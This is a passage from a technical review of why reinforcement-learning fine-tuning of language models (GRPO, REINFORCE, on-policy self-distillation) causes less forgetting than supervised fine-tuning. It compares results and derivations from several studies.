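Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of the correct answers lowers that of the wrong ones anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same fact to extend their theory from REINFORCE to GRPO, since subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their expected direction. Some of that noise arises in cases like the group of five correct answers, where REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever five wordings the model happened to produce, although other correct wordings would earn the same reward.

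Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much one prompt counts compared with another. In a large group with success rate p, the average size of the weights is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is greatest when p is 50%, as *Learning on the Job* (2025) points out. A prompt the model solves 10% of the time gets 60% as much weight as one it solves half the time. Without the division, it would get only 36%. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size.

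### Training with and without wrong answers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether GRPO forgets little because it uses on-policy data or because it uses negative examples. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods, one for each combination of the two factors.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE | GRPO |
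| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO used the SFT data as correct answers and took wrong answers from an external model. The researchers compared how each method traded off new-task accuracy against scores on older benchmarks. REINFORCE's trade-off was much like GRPO's, and SimPO's was much like SFT's. The researchers concluded that on-policy data matters and negative examples do not.

The learning rates overlapped, from 1e-5 to 5e-5 for reinforcement learning and from 1e-5 to 9e-5 for SFT and SimPO, so a large difference in learning rate is unlikely to explain the split. But the experiment covered only one task and one small model, and REINFORCE and GRPO may have produced similar results because their updates were nearly the same. The GRPO runs used the Dr. GRPO loss, which in its original form doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If these runs didn't either, both methods had essentially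 the same expected update, and with 64 answers per prompt, noise would have added relatively little difference between them.

So the experiment is good evidence that a method can retain prior behavior without explicit negative weights. It can't show that lowering the model's own wrong answers is unimportant, because REINFORCE does that too. SimPO doesn't fill this gap, since it pushes down another model's mistakes, which the model in training might never have made. (It also uses no reference model, unlike preference methods whose "implicit reward" is a log-ratio to one.)

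Chen and colleagues compared REINFORCE with GRPO on three tasks. Each cell gives the gain and then the drop, in points.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
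| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The cleanest comparison with SFT is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and forgot nothing, while SFT had a drop of 29.2. On MMLU, REINFORCE gained two or three points less than SFT but again forgot far less.

The comparison with GRPO is much weaker. On Countdown, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. Its prior performance barely dropped in either case, but it might have forgotten more with REINFORCE if it had reached the same accuracy as with GRPO. A fairer test would train Llama with REINFORCE until its gain matched GRPO's.

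On IFEval, REINFORCE caused more forgetting than GRPO. Llama gained nearly the same amount with both methods, but its drop was 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Qwen gained a third as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO and still had a larger drop. For each point gained, Qwen lost 0.51 points with REINFORCE and 0.23 with SFT. Chen and colleagues conclude that forgetting is similarly low with REINFORCE and that the advantage mainly affects how much the model learns. This conclusion fits the MMLU and Countdown results better than the IFEval results.

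Noisy gradient estimates could explain the IFEval results, because a group of five responses gives only a rough estimate and REINFORCE has no baseline to reduce the variance. If the REINFORCE runs had no KL penalty, that could also explain part of Llama's larger drop, since IFEval was the task where removing the penalty from GRPO made a difference for Llama. The table has no error bars, so the results could also be due to chance.

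*CoRPO* (2025) instead makes the weights on failures more negative. When rewards are graded, a failed answer can score above its group's average, and GRPO then makes it more likely. CoRPO raises the baseline so that failures always get negative weights. A model trained on coding with CoRPO did better on mathematics than one trained with GRPO, particularly on hard problems. So stronger negative weights need not harm abilities outside the training task, though this comparison doesn't show how much either model lost from its starting level.

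### Changing the baseline and the scale

Lai and colleagues ran their series of seven image-and-text tasks with RLOO and ReMax as well as GRPO, at the same learning rate and batch size. ReMax samples one answer and weights it by its reward minus the reward of the greedy answer, which the model produces by picking the most likely token at every step. If the greedy answer is correct, a correct sample gets a weight of 0 and a wrong one gets −1. If the greedy answer is wrong, a correct sample gets +1 and a wrong one gets 0.

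| Method | Forgetting score | Final accuracy on the seven tasks (%) | MMLU-Pro with reasoning (%) | MMLU-Pro, direct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 49.5 | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| GRPO | −2.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 42.2 |
| RLOO | −2.1 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 39.7 |
| ReMax | −3.8 | 53.9 | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| SFT | −10.4 | 54.0 | 30.6 | 30.1 |

Apart from a constant factor, RLOO's weights are GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation, so comparing the two methods tests the effect of that division. RLOO caused about as little forgetting as GRPO on the trained tasks and slightly more on MMLU-Pro. The division therefore seems unnecessary for low forgetting here. It may also matter little for learning, since *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports nearly identical training on school mathematics problems without it.

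ReMax trains on on-policy data but still lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning, closer to SFT's loss of 16.9 than to GRPO's small improvement. This suggests that on-policy data alone may not prevent forgetting. ReMax's accuracy on direct answers held up, so the model probably kept much of its knowledge but reasoned worse. However, each method was run only once, and ReMax's noisier baseline may have made its result less reliable.

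Lou and colleagues argue that the scale can matter when a model learns tasks one after another. When nearly all answers are correct, as often happens near the end of a task, the standard deviation is small and the weights become large. If one answer in a group of 64 is wrong, GRPO gives it a weight of about −7.9. At the start of the next task, the weights shrink just when the model needs to learn quickly. Their remedy, the smoothing step in RaPO, replaces the standard deviation with a running average that carries over between tasks. This kept the size of the weights steadier and made learning smoother. The scale may matter more for RaPO than for GRPO because RaPO's drift bonus creates small differences in reward between correct answers, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns these into full-sized updates.

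GRPO also limits updates through clipping, which stops an answer from contributing further once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio since the model wrote it. In the school mathematics experiments, plain REINFORCE collapsed without clipping. But Chen and colleagues updated their models immediately after sampling, so clipping never took effect. GRPO still caused little forgetting.

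### Do updates concentrate on problems within the model's reach?

Lai and colleagues have a rival explanation, which changed between versions of their paper. The earlier version credits the variance of the rewards. It defines the forgetting risk of an update g as gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the earlier tasks, so an update is risky if it moves weights to which the old answers are sensitive. Under some technical assumptions, they derive

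average risk of a reinforcement learning update ≈ Var(r) · risk of an SFT update

Multiplying an update by A multiplies its risk by A². If A is the reward minus its average, the average of A² is the variance of the reward. In the group of five, the variance is (2 · 0.36 + 3 · 0.16) / 5 = 0.24. The variance can't exceed 0.25 for rewards between 0 and 1, so reinforcement learning should have at most a quarter of SFT's risk.

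This argument does not work for GRPO. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the average of A² in the same group is (2 · 1.5 + 3 · 0.667) / 5 = 1. It is 1 for any group with unequal rewards, so the predicted reduction disappears. RLOO keeps the reduction, yet it had almost the same forgetting score as GRPO. The paper's explanation in words also reverses the formula, describing updates as gentler when rewards vary more. The formula treats the model's own answers and the given ones as equally risky apart from their weights, which leaves out any effect of on-policy data.

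The 2026 version instead emphasizes RL's selectivity and leaves a rigorous theory to future work. A prompt produces no update if every answer to it gets the same reward, so training concentrates on prompts that the model can sometimes solve. SFT trains on every prompt, including ones far beyond the model's ability. Lai and colleagues argue that noise from these hard examples can build up over a series of tasks. In their view, on-policy data helps because it keeps training within the model's current competence.

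The two papers that criticize the earlier account describe it differently. Chen and colleagues read it as crediting a particular advantage estimator, while Shenfeld and colleagues read it as crediting negative examples. Chen and colleagues are closer, since the variance formula depends on how the method computes the advantage. Neither description fits the newer account. The REINFORCE experiments don't refute that newer account, because REINFORCE also skips prompts on which every answer is wrong.

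How selective GRPO is depends on the group size. If the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, a group of five has a 90% chance of containing only wrong answers. For a group of 64, the chance is 27%. Shenfeld and colleagues used groups of 64 and still saw little forgetting, so frequent skipping may not be necessary to limit forgetting, though how often GRPO skipped prompts also depends on how hard they were.

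The reward that Lai and colleagues used makes GRPO even less selective, because a tenth of the reward depends on the answer's format. If all five answers are wrong but two have the right format, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two correctly formatted answers get weights of +1.22 and the other three get −0.82, the same as if two answers had been correct.

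The paper gives little direct evidence that the reward itself protects prior behavior. Its comparison of easy and hard samples measures training accuracy, not forgetting. The paper also proposes a filtering method, RIF-RFT, in which the model attempts each new prompt a few times before training, and only prompts with at least one rewarded answer are kept. The filter kept 48% of the data and cut training time by about 44%. But forgetting was worse, with a score of −4.5 compared with −2.3 for GRPO on all the data, and final accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%.

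If hard prompts were a major cause of forgetting under GRPO, removing them should have reduced forgetting, or made no difference because GRPO already skips many of them. Instead, forgetting increased. One possible reason is that the KL penalty still applies to prompts on which every answer fails, so removing them weakens its pull toward the reference model. The filter also discards prompts that the model might have learned to solve later in training.

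The filter seems better than discarding data at random. On the last two tasks alone, its forgetting score was −0.31, compared with −0.80 for a random subset of the same size. But stricter filters did worse. In a three-task series with a smaller model, requiring an average reward above 0.2 instead of above zero lowered final accuracy on every task, including the first.

A stronger test of the account would apply the same filter to SFT. Self-SFT comes close, because it keeps only the starting model's correct answers and so leaves out every prompt the model failed five times. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-1B still dropped 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. Restricting training to prompts within the model's initial competence was not enough to prevent forgetting at that learning rate.

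### Random rewards

To isolate what the reward contributes, researchers could keep the on-policy sampling and assign rewards by coin flip. The weights on the sampled answers would be as large as usual but would not depend on which answers are correct. The expected update would be zero, so any forgetting would come from noise or from details such as clipping. No published experiment appears to do this and measure forgetting.

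A model trained with random rewards would not necessarily stay close to where it started. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to train checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on arithmetic problems. One experiment used fixed sets of answers, so the data was off-policy after the first update. A checkpoint from shortly after the main pretraining stage started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs when trained on its own earlier answers. The best run reached 57.0%.

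In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards can therefore bring out an ability the model already has, and perhaps suppress others.

A forgetting experiment with random rewards would need to account for the small gains they usually produce. One option is to compare the random-reward model with one trained by ordinary GRPO, after the same number of updates and a similar amount of weight change. If both models retained their old abilities equally well, on-policy sampling would be the likelier explanation. If the random-reward model forgot much more, an informative reward would be part of what protects those abilities, perhaps because it gives the updates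 a consistent direction.

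## How close to the current model must the training samples be?

Forgetting can stay low even when the training samples do not come from the exact current model. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused little forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass over the training prompts), but a lot when every epoch reused answers the model had written before training. How recently the answers were written cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SFT on answers saved from a separate reinforcement learning run also caused little forgetting.

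The table orders the sources of training answers roughly by their distance from the current model.

| Who writes the answers | Method | Age of the answers when the model learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| The current model, for every update | REINFORCE, GRPO | New |
| A recent version of the model | GRPO with reused or delayed samples | One update or more |
| The model at the start of each epoch | Iterative-SFT | Up to one epoch |
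| The starting model | Self-SFT | Up to the whole run |
| A copy of the model during GRPO training | SFT on GRPO traces | From a separate run |
| A person or an unrelated model | SFT | From elsewhere |

Suppose a model writes five answers to each of 12,000 questions and half are correct. With batches of 128, one epoch on the correct answers takes about 234 updates. By the end of an epoch, Iterative-SFT is training on answers that are about 234 updates old, while Self-SFT is training on answers about 470 updates old by the end of a second epoch. How far the model moves in that time depends on the learning rate.

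### Answers from the starting model

Self-SFT uses a fixed dataset of the correct answers among the five that the starting model wrote for each prompt. The table shows the drop, in points, for Chen and colleagues' two smallest models.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
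| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On MMLU, both models forgot more after training on their own answers (Self-SFT) than after training on answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On IFEval, Self-SFT caused less forgetting than SFT but more than GRPO.

These drops are surprising because the ideal target of Self-SFT is close to the starting model. With unlimited samples, that target would be the starting model's own distribution of answers with the wrong ones removed. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other always-correct distribution q has a smaller KL(q‖start). If the starting model solves a prompt 40% of the time, the target's KL is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92.

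But five samples cover very few of the possible wordings. If two of the samples are correct, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives those two exact texts a probability of 0.5 each. If each text started with a one-in-a-million chance, KL(trained‖start) would be about 13 at that point. Two epochs are unlikely to take the model that far, but training moves it in that direction.

The learning rate probably made this worse. Chen and colleagues trained the small models at 1e-4, twenty times the rate they used for the 7- and 8-billion-weight models. When they lowered the rate to 1e-5, Self-SFT caused less forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

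### New answers each epoch

In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new answers at the start of each epoch, the reward function removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. Chen and colleagues ran enough rounds to match SFT's accuracy on the new task. They tested Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on IFEval and MMLU.

Iterative-SFT was at least as accurate as SFT and caused mild or no forgetting. The researchers measured its drop relative to GRPO's, and GRPO's drop was only about half a point for the smaller model on both tasks. Regenerating the answers therefore seems to have removed most of the 14-point drop that this model had after Self-SFT on MMLU.

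Self-SFT trains on the same answers twice, so comparing it with Iterative-SFT does not isolate the effect of freshness. In the first epoch, both methods use answers from the starting model, so they should cause similar forgetting if their other settings match. The gap would then appear in the second epoch, when Self-SFT repeats old answers and Iterative-SFT uses new ones. A useful control would train the second epoch on another set of answers from the starting model, which would remove the repetition but keep the answers stale. The experiment did not include the Llama models, so it does not show whether renewing the answers would have prevented the 34.6-point drop.

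### Stale samples in reinforcement learning

Much practical reinforcement learning renews its samples less often than every update but more often than every epoch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives three reasons why GRPO is rarely fully on-policy. Developers reuse answers for several updates, they generate answers on some machines while training on others, and small numerical differences between the two systems change the token probabilities. In the notation of *GAC* (2026), the model at update t may learn from answers it wrote at update t − τ, where τ is the delay.

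The 2026 studies of stale samples are mainly about whether training stays stable and accurate. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* presents a version of GRPO that stays stable with a reuse setting of 1,024, so the model rarely needs new samples. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) covers which combinations of delay and learning rate make training fail.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) tests replay, in which a model trains on stored answers as well as new ones. Simple replay gave no consistent benefit across three models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and it lowered the largest model's average score on five benchmarks. A more selective method, which limits the age of stored answers, worked better. It also made correct answers 23% to 34% longer relative to wrong ones, so replay can change how a model writes as well as its accuracy.

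None of these results shows whether stale samples cause more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reused each batch of samples at most once in their language model experiments, and they note that they did not study algorithms that are online (the model keeps producing new samples during training) but off-policy. A direct test would vary the delay between sampling and training from zero to about a thousand updates, and measure how much performance on old tasks drops for the same gain on the new task. It would also have to vary the learning rate, because a delay of 100 small updates may matter less than a delay of ten large ones.

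### Answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues also tested GRPO's samples separately from its training method. They saved the answers a model wrote during GRPO and used them for SFT. Each answer was on-policy when the GRPO model wrote it, but most were off-policy for the SFT model. SFT on these answers produced slightly smaller gains than GRPO and slightly more forgetting.

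The GRPO traces caused little forgetting, even though many came from a model that had already changed and so should be further from the starting model than Self-SFT's answers are. Distance alone therefore does not explain the result. The number and variety of the answers could explain the difference, since a GRPO run records answers from many stages of training, whereas Self-SFT uses one small set. Matching the two datasets for size and number of answers per prompt would test this.

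Shenfeld and colleagues ran a related experiment with answers from a model that had finished its reinforcement learning. They used ParityMNIST, a task in which a small network labels images of handwritten digits and any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct, so a 4 can be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They first trained the network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing, then on the parity task alone. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing images.

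One version of ordinary SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and it forgot more than reinforcement learning did at the same parity accuracy. But when the labels came from a network trained with reinforcement learning, SFT matched that network on both tasks, within noise. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with, not on the algorithm used to train it.

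On-policy sampling may therefore matter mainly because it finds good answers near the model's existing behavior, which another model can then learn through SFT. ParityMNIST is limited evidence for this because each image has only ten possible labels, so a dataset can convey nearly the whole distribution over them. A few sampled solutions to a mathematics problem convey much less of the distribution over possible solutions. The GRPO traces are better evidence for language models, although training on them still caused slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

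### Text that the model already finds likely

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit of self-generated text to its low perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. For one token, it is 1 divided by the token's probability, and for a text, it is the geometric mean of those values. For Llama 3 8B, the solutions supplied with a set of Python exercises had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.16 for the model's own solutions.

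In SFT, unlikely target tokens also produce larger gradients. The gradient on a target token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.1 for one with a probability of 90%.

To test whether low perplexity is enough, Wu and colleagues kept the given answers but excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 40%). This usually removed 20% to 24% of the tokens. The model still read the masked tokens as context but did not learn to produce them. The researchers compared masking with using data the model generated, either a correct, low-perplexity answer chosen from 32 it wrote for each problem or its rephrasing of the given answer.

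Each cell in the table shows the change on the new task and then the average change on other tasks, as a percentage of the original score.

| Training answers | Llama 3 8B, code | Llama 3 8B, mathematics | Gemma 2 2B, code | Gemma 2 2B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | −2.2 / −34.7 | −17.8 / −14.1 | −21.8 / −38.2 | −22.8 / −36.7 |
| Rephrased | −9.6 / −5.3 | +4.8 / −1.1 | −4.7 / −3.2 | −28.8 / −14.1 |
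| The model's own | +1.6 / +3.1 | +9.6 / +0.3 | +5.7 / −8.1 | +9.1 / −1.7 |
| Given, with unlikely tokens masked | +3.2 / −0.2 | +6.4 / −0.3 | 0.0 / +0.4 | +7.8 / −2.9 |

Masking preserved other abilities about as well as the model's own answers did, without any sampling. This suggests that a model can learn from off-policy answers without much forgetting if training skips the tokens it finds unlikely. (Correcting the model's own answers with as few edits as possible is another way to get familiar text.)

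However, the comparison with ordinary SFT is weak, because SFT on the given answers made the models worse even at the task they were trained on. With a learning rate of 1e-7 rather than 2e-5, SFT on code improved Llama's new-task score by 1.3% and lowered its other scores by only 1.6%. A much smaller learning rate therefore also removed most of the forgetting, though masking worked at both rates.

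One ablation also fits poorly with the perplexity explanation. When Wu and colleagues trained Gemma on code, masking a random 25% of tokens cut the performance loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the 25% with the lowest perplexity cut it to 7.9%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require choosing the high-perplexity tokens, although only that choice eliminated the loss and kept the new-task score from falling.

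Masking may work partly by making updates smaller. The norm of the change in Llama's weights was 17.75 after SFT on the given code, 6.53 after training on its own answers and 0.55 after masking. Wu and colleagues used dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, to get changes of 0.54 to 0.75 without masking. These models still lost 3.5% to 11.2% on other tasks, so the size of the change does not fully explain masking's benefit.

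Large differences in training may explain why Wu and colleagues succeeded with self-generated answers while Chen and colleagues saw heavy forgetting after Self-SFT. Wu and colleagues' code dataset had only 374 training problems, compared with 12,000 MMLU questions for Chen and colleagues. They also used LoRA, with a lower learning rate than Chen and colleagues used for their small models, and selected for low perplexity among 32 samples. Low perplexity at the start of training is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting in every setting.

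### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and according to *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026), it mostly amplifies and combines behaviors the model already has. Developers therefore still need outside data to teach a model recent facts or tasks it cannot yet do. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to learn from such data on-policy. The same model acts as student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the given answer.

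Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes an answer after reading only the prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the given answer, then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position.
4. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's.

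The basic objective is to minimize

L_SDFT = KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_T(·|x, c)), with answers sampled from π(·|x)

where π is the student, π_T is the teacher and c is the given answer. In practice, the researchers got better results with KL(teacher‖student), still computed on the student's samples. Suppose the student gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "multiply" 0.3, while the teacher, having read the solution, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. KL(teacher‖student) at that position is about 0.53, and training shifts the student toward "multiply". The student gets this kind of guidance at every token.

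SDFT can also be written as reinforcement learning with the reward

r(x, y, c) = log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x)

An answer earns a positive reward if putting c in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce it. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward is ln 10, or about 2.3. The derivation takes the ideal solution to KL-penalized reinforcement learning and solves for the reward r, which is the log-ratio of the ideal model's probability to the current model's, up to constants. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues then assume that the model with c in its prompt approximates the ideal model.

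This assumption was tested with Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task. The model chose the right tool call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time as the teacher, with the given answer in its prompt. The teacher also stayed closer to the starting model than an SFT model did, with a KL(model‖start) of 0.68 compared with 1.26. The teacher is prompted to write its own response, which discourages it from copying the given answer.

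The table below shows accuracy on the new task, then average accuracy on six earlier benchmarks, both in percent. DFT reweights the given answers to imitate on-policy samples. "Re-invocation" adds a second stage after SFT, in which the model learns from the starting model on general prompts.

| Method | Chemistry questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
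| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT with re-invocation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on all three tasks, and its average score on the earlier benchmarks fell by at most one point. But accuracy on one of those benchmarks, IFEval, fell from 74.3% to 66.8% after training on chemistry with SDFT, and to 35.3% with SFT. The researchers chose each method's settings by new-task accuracy alone, and Joshi and colleagues found that SFT was much more competitive when they tuned it for retention too.

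SDFT also preserved a model's long reasoning. Before training, Olmo-3-7B-Think wrote an average of 4,612 tokens per medical answer. The training data contained no reasoning, and SFT on it cut the average to 3,273 tokens and lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, the model averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

A model trained on on-policy samples can still move far from where it started. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that each SDFT update pulls the student toward matching the teacher completely. The teacher must therefore preserve the old behavior for the student to keep it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models the teacher as a mixture of old and new behavior, and the answer the teacher is given changes the share of each.

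Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested whether a good teacher is enough without on-policy samples. They trained models on fixed answers from the same teacher, using either ordinary SFT or matching the teacher's token probabilities. Both beat SFT on the original answers but did worse than SDFT on tool use. But this comparison measured new-task accuracy, so it does not show that on-policy samples caused the better retention.

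*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured retention in a small experiment. A model trained with SFT in a "stress" setting had a retention ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a model that learned from a "stress teacher" on its own samples. But the more controlled distillation study by Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent advantage for on-policy samples.

SDFT also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even though their own prompts included no such text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also found it hard to teach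 step-by-step reasoning to a model that doesn't already do it, because SDFT struggles when a task requires a very different way of answering.

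## Can a penalty or reference model protect training on fixed answers?

The reverse of removing the KL penalty from GRPO is to keep SFT's fixed answers and add a penalty or a reference model to the loss. If this stops forgetting, on-policy data is not necessary to prevent it. Several methods do stop forgetting this way, but the result depends heavily on which text the loss uses to compare the new and old models.

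### Three losses on the same corrections

In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) collected math problems that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, corrected the faulty steps in each answer and kept the rest, including the style. Lin and Han discarded corrections that differed too much from the original answer, which left 4,000 pairs of a wrong answer and its correction. Qwen3-8B assigned such corrections high probability, with an average perplexity of only 1.60 on a sample of them.

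They then trained the model on these pairs with three losses. Plain SFT raises the probability of the corrected answer g. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer g to the wrong answer b. Reward-SFT uses only g, like SFT, but borrows DPO's comparison with a reference model:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

L_DPO = −log σ( r(x, g) − r(x, b) )

L_Reward-SFT = −log σ( r(x, g) )

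Here π₀ is the frozen starting model, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. Accuracy on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell steadily during plain SFT but held up with DPO and Reward-SFT. Since Reward-SFT trains on the same answers as SFT, Lin and Han concluded that the reference model in the loss prevents forgetting.

The table shows accuracy in percent, and the math column averages six tests. In Connect4, the model has to find the winning moves in positions from the board game. SPoT is the researchers' full method, which also learns from the wrong answers.

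| Training | Math | Science (GPQA) | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own answers | 41.0 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 47.3 | 49.1 | 3.1 | 81.5 |
| SFT on the corrections | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| SPoT | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

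SFT on the model's own filtered samples barely improved its math and lowered IFEval by 1.5 points, which fits the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw with Self-SFT. Training on the corrections improved its math more but lowered IFEval by 3 points. These differences are larger than the noise from testing, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points on IFEval. That estimate comes from testing the same trained models repeatedly, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

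### What the reference model does to the updates

The quantity r measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. It is not a task reward, despite its name, and a wrong answer could also have a high r. The name comes from the derivation that also gives SDFT its reward. DPO's version uses the current model in place of the ideal one and the starting model as the reference. Reward-SFT uses DPO's formula, but its loss contains no KL penalty.

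The gradient shows what the formula does. The derivative of −log σ(r) with respect to r is −(1 − σ(r)). Because π₀ is frozen, the gradient of r is β times the gradient of log π(g|x). Multiplying the two gives

∇L_Reward-SFT = −β · (1 − σ(r)) · ∇log π(g|x)

For plain SFT, the gradient is −∇log π(g|x). On each answer, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only by the factor β(1 − σ(r)). With β = 0.1, this factor is 0.05 at the start of training, when r is 0. When r reaches 10, the factor is about 0.0000045, so the gradient on that answer, relative to SFT's, is about 11,000 times smaller than at the start.

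An r of 10 requires the whole answer to become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, but in an answer of 1,000 tokens, that means making each token only about 10% more likely on average. That would lower a perplexity of 1.60 to 1.45.

The factor makes training on an answer fade out once the answer has become sufficiently more likely than it was. Lin and Han describe this as automatic early stopping for each example. That seems more accurate than their other term, "elastic tether", because the factor is never negative and so never pulls the model back toward the reference.

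### Is it the reference model, or less training?

If Reward-SFT works by stopping early, it should be compared with plain SFT at a lower learning rate or with fewer updates. Lin and Han don't report that comparison. They trained the SFT models at a learning rate of 5e-6 and SPoT at 1e-6, and kept the same five-to-one ratio for Llama-3.1-8B. They give no learning rate for Reward-SFT or DPO. They say they tuned the baselines, but not whether they did so for math accuracy or for retention. IFEval accuracy fell throughout plain SFT, so an earlier checkpoint would have forgotten less, though it might also have learned less.

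The models trained with the two losses that best isolate the reference model's effect also failed to learn the task. Math accuracy rose by 0.1 points with DPO and fell by 1.5 with Reward-SFT, compared with a rise of 3.7 with plain SFT. Lin and Han attribute Reward-SFT's failure to the text that each correction shares with the wrong answer, since making one more likely does the same to the other. But plain SFT on the corrections has the same problem and still improved math accuracy. Early stopping could be a simpler explanation, although these two models must have changed more than slightly, because their Connect4 scores roughly tripled.

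A lower learning rate would reproduce only part of what Reward-SFT does. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so it would largely cancel a constant factor of 0.05 in the gradients. It would not fully cancel a factor that shrinks during a run of only 250 updates, or one that differs between answers. A closer control, which needs no reference model, would be plain SFT that drops each answer once its perplexity falls below a fixed level.

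SPoT is better evidence because it improved math by 5.3 points and IFEval by 1.8. Its loss is

L_SPoT = −log σ( r(x, g) − δ ) − log σ( δ − r(x, b) )

where δ is a running average of r over the correct and wrong answers. As r rises, so does δ, which keeps training on the correct answers from fading out too soon. With δ fixed at zero, the model learned slightly less math (51.5%) and did slightly better on IFEval (85.8%).

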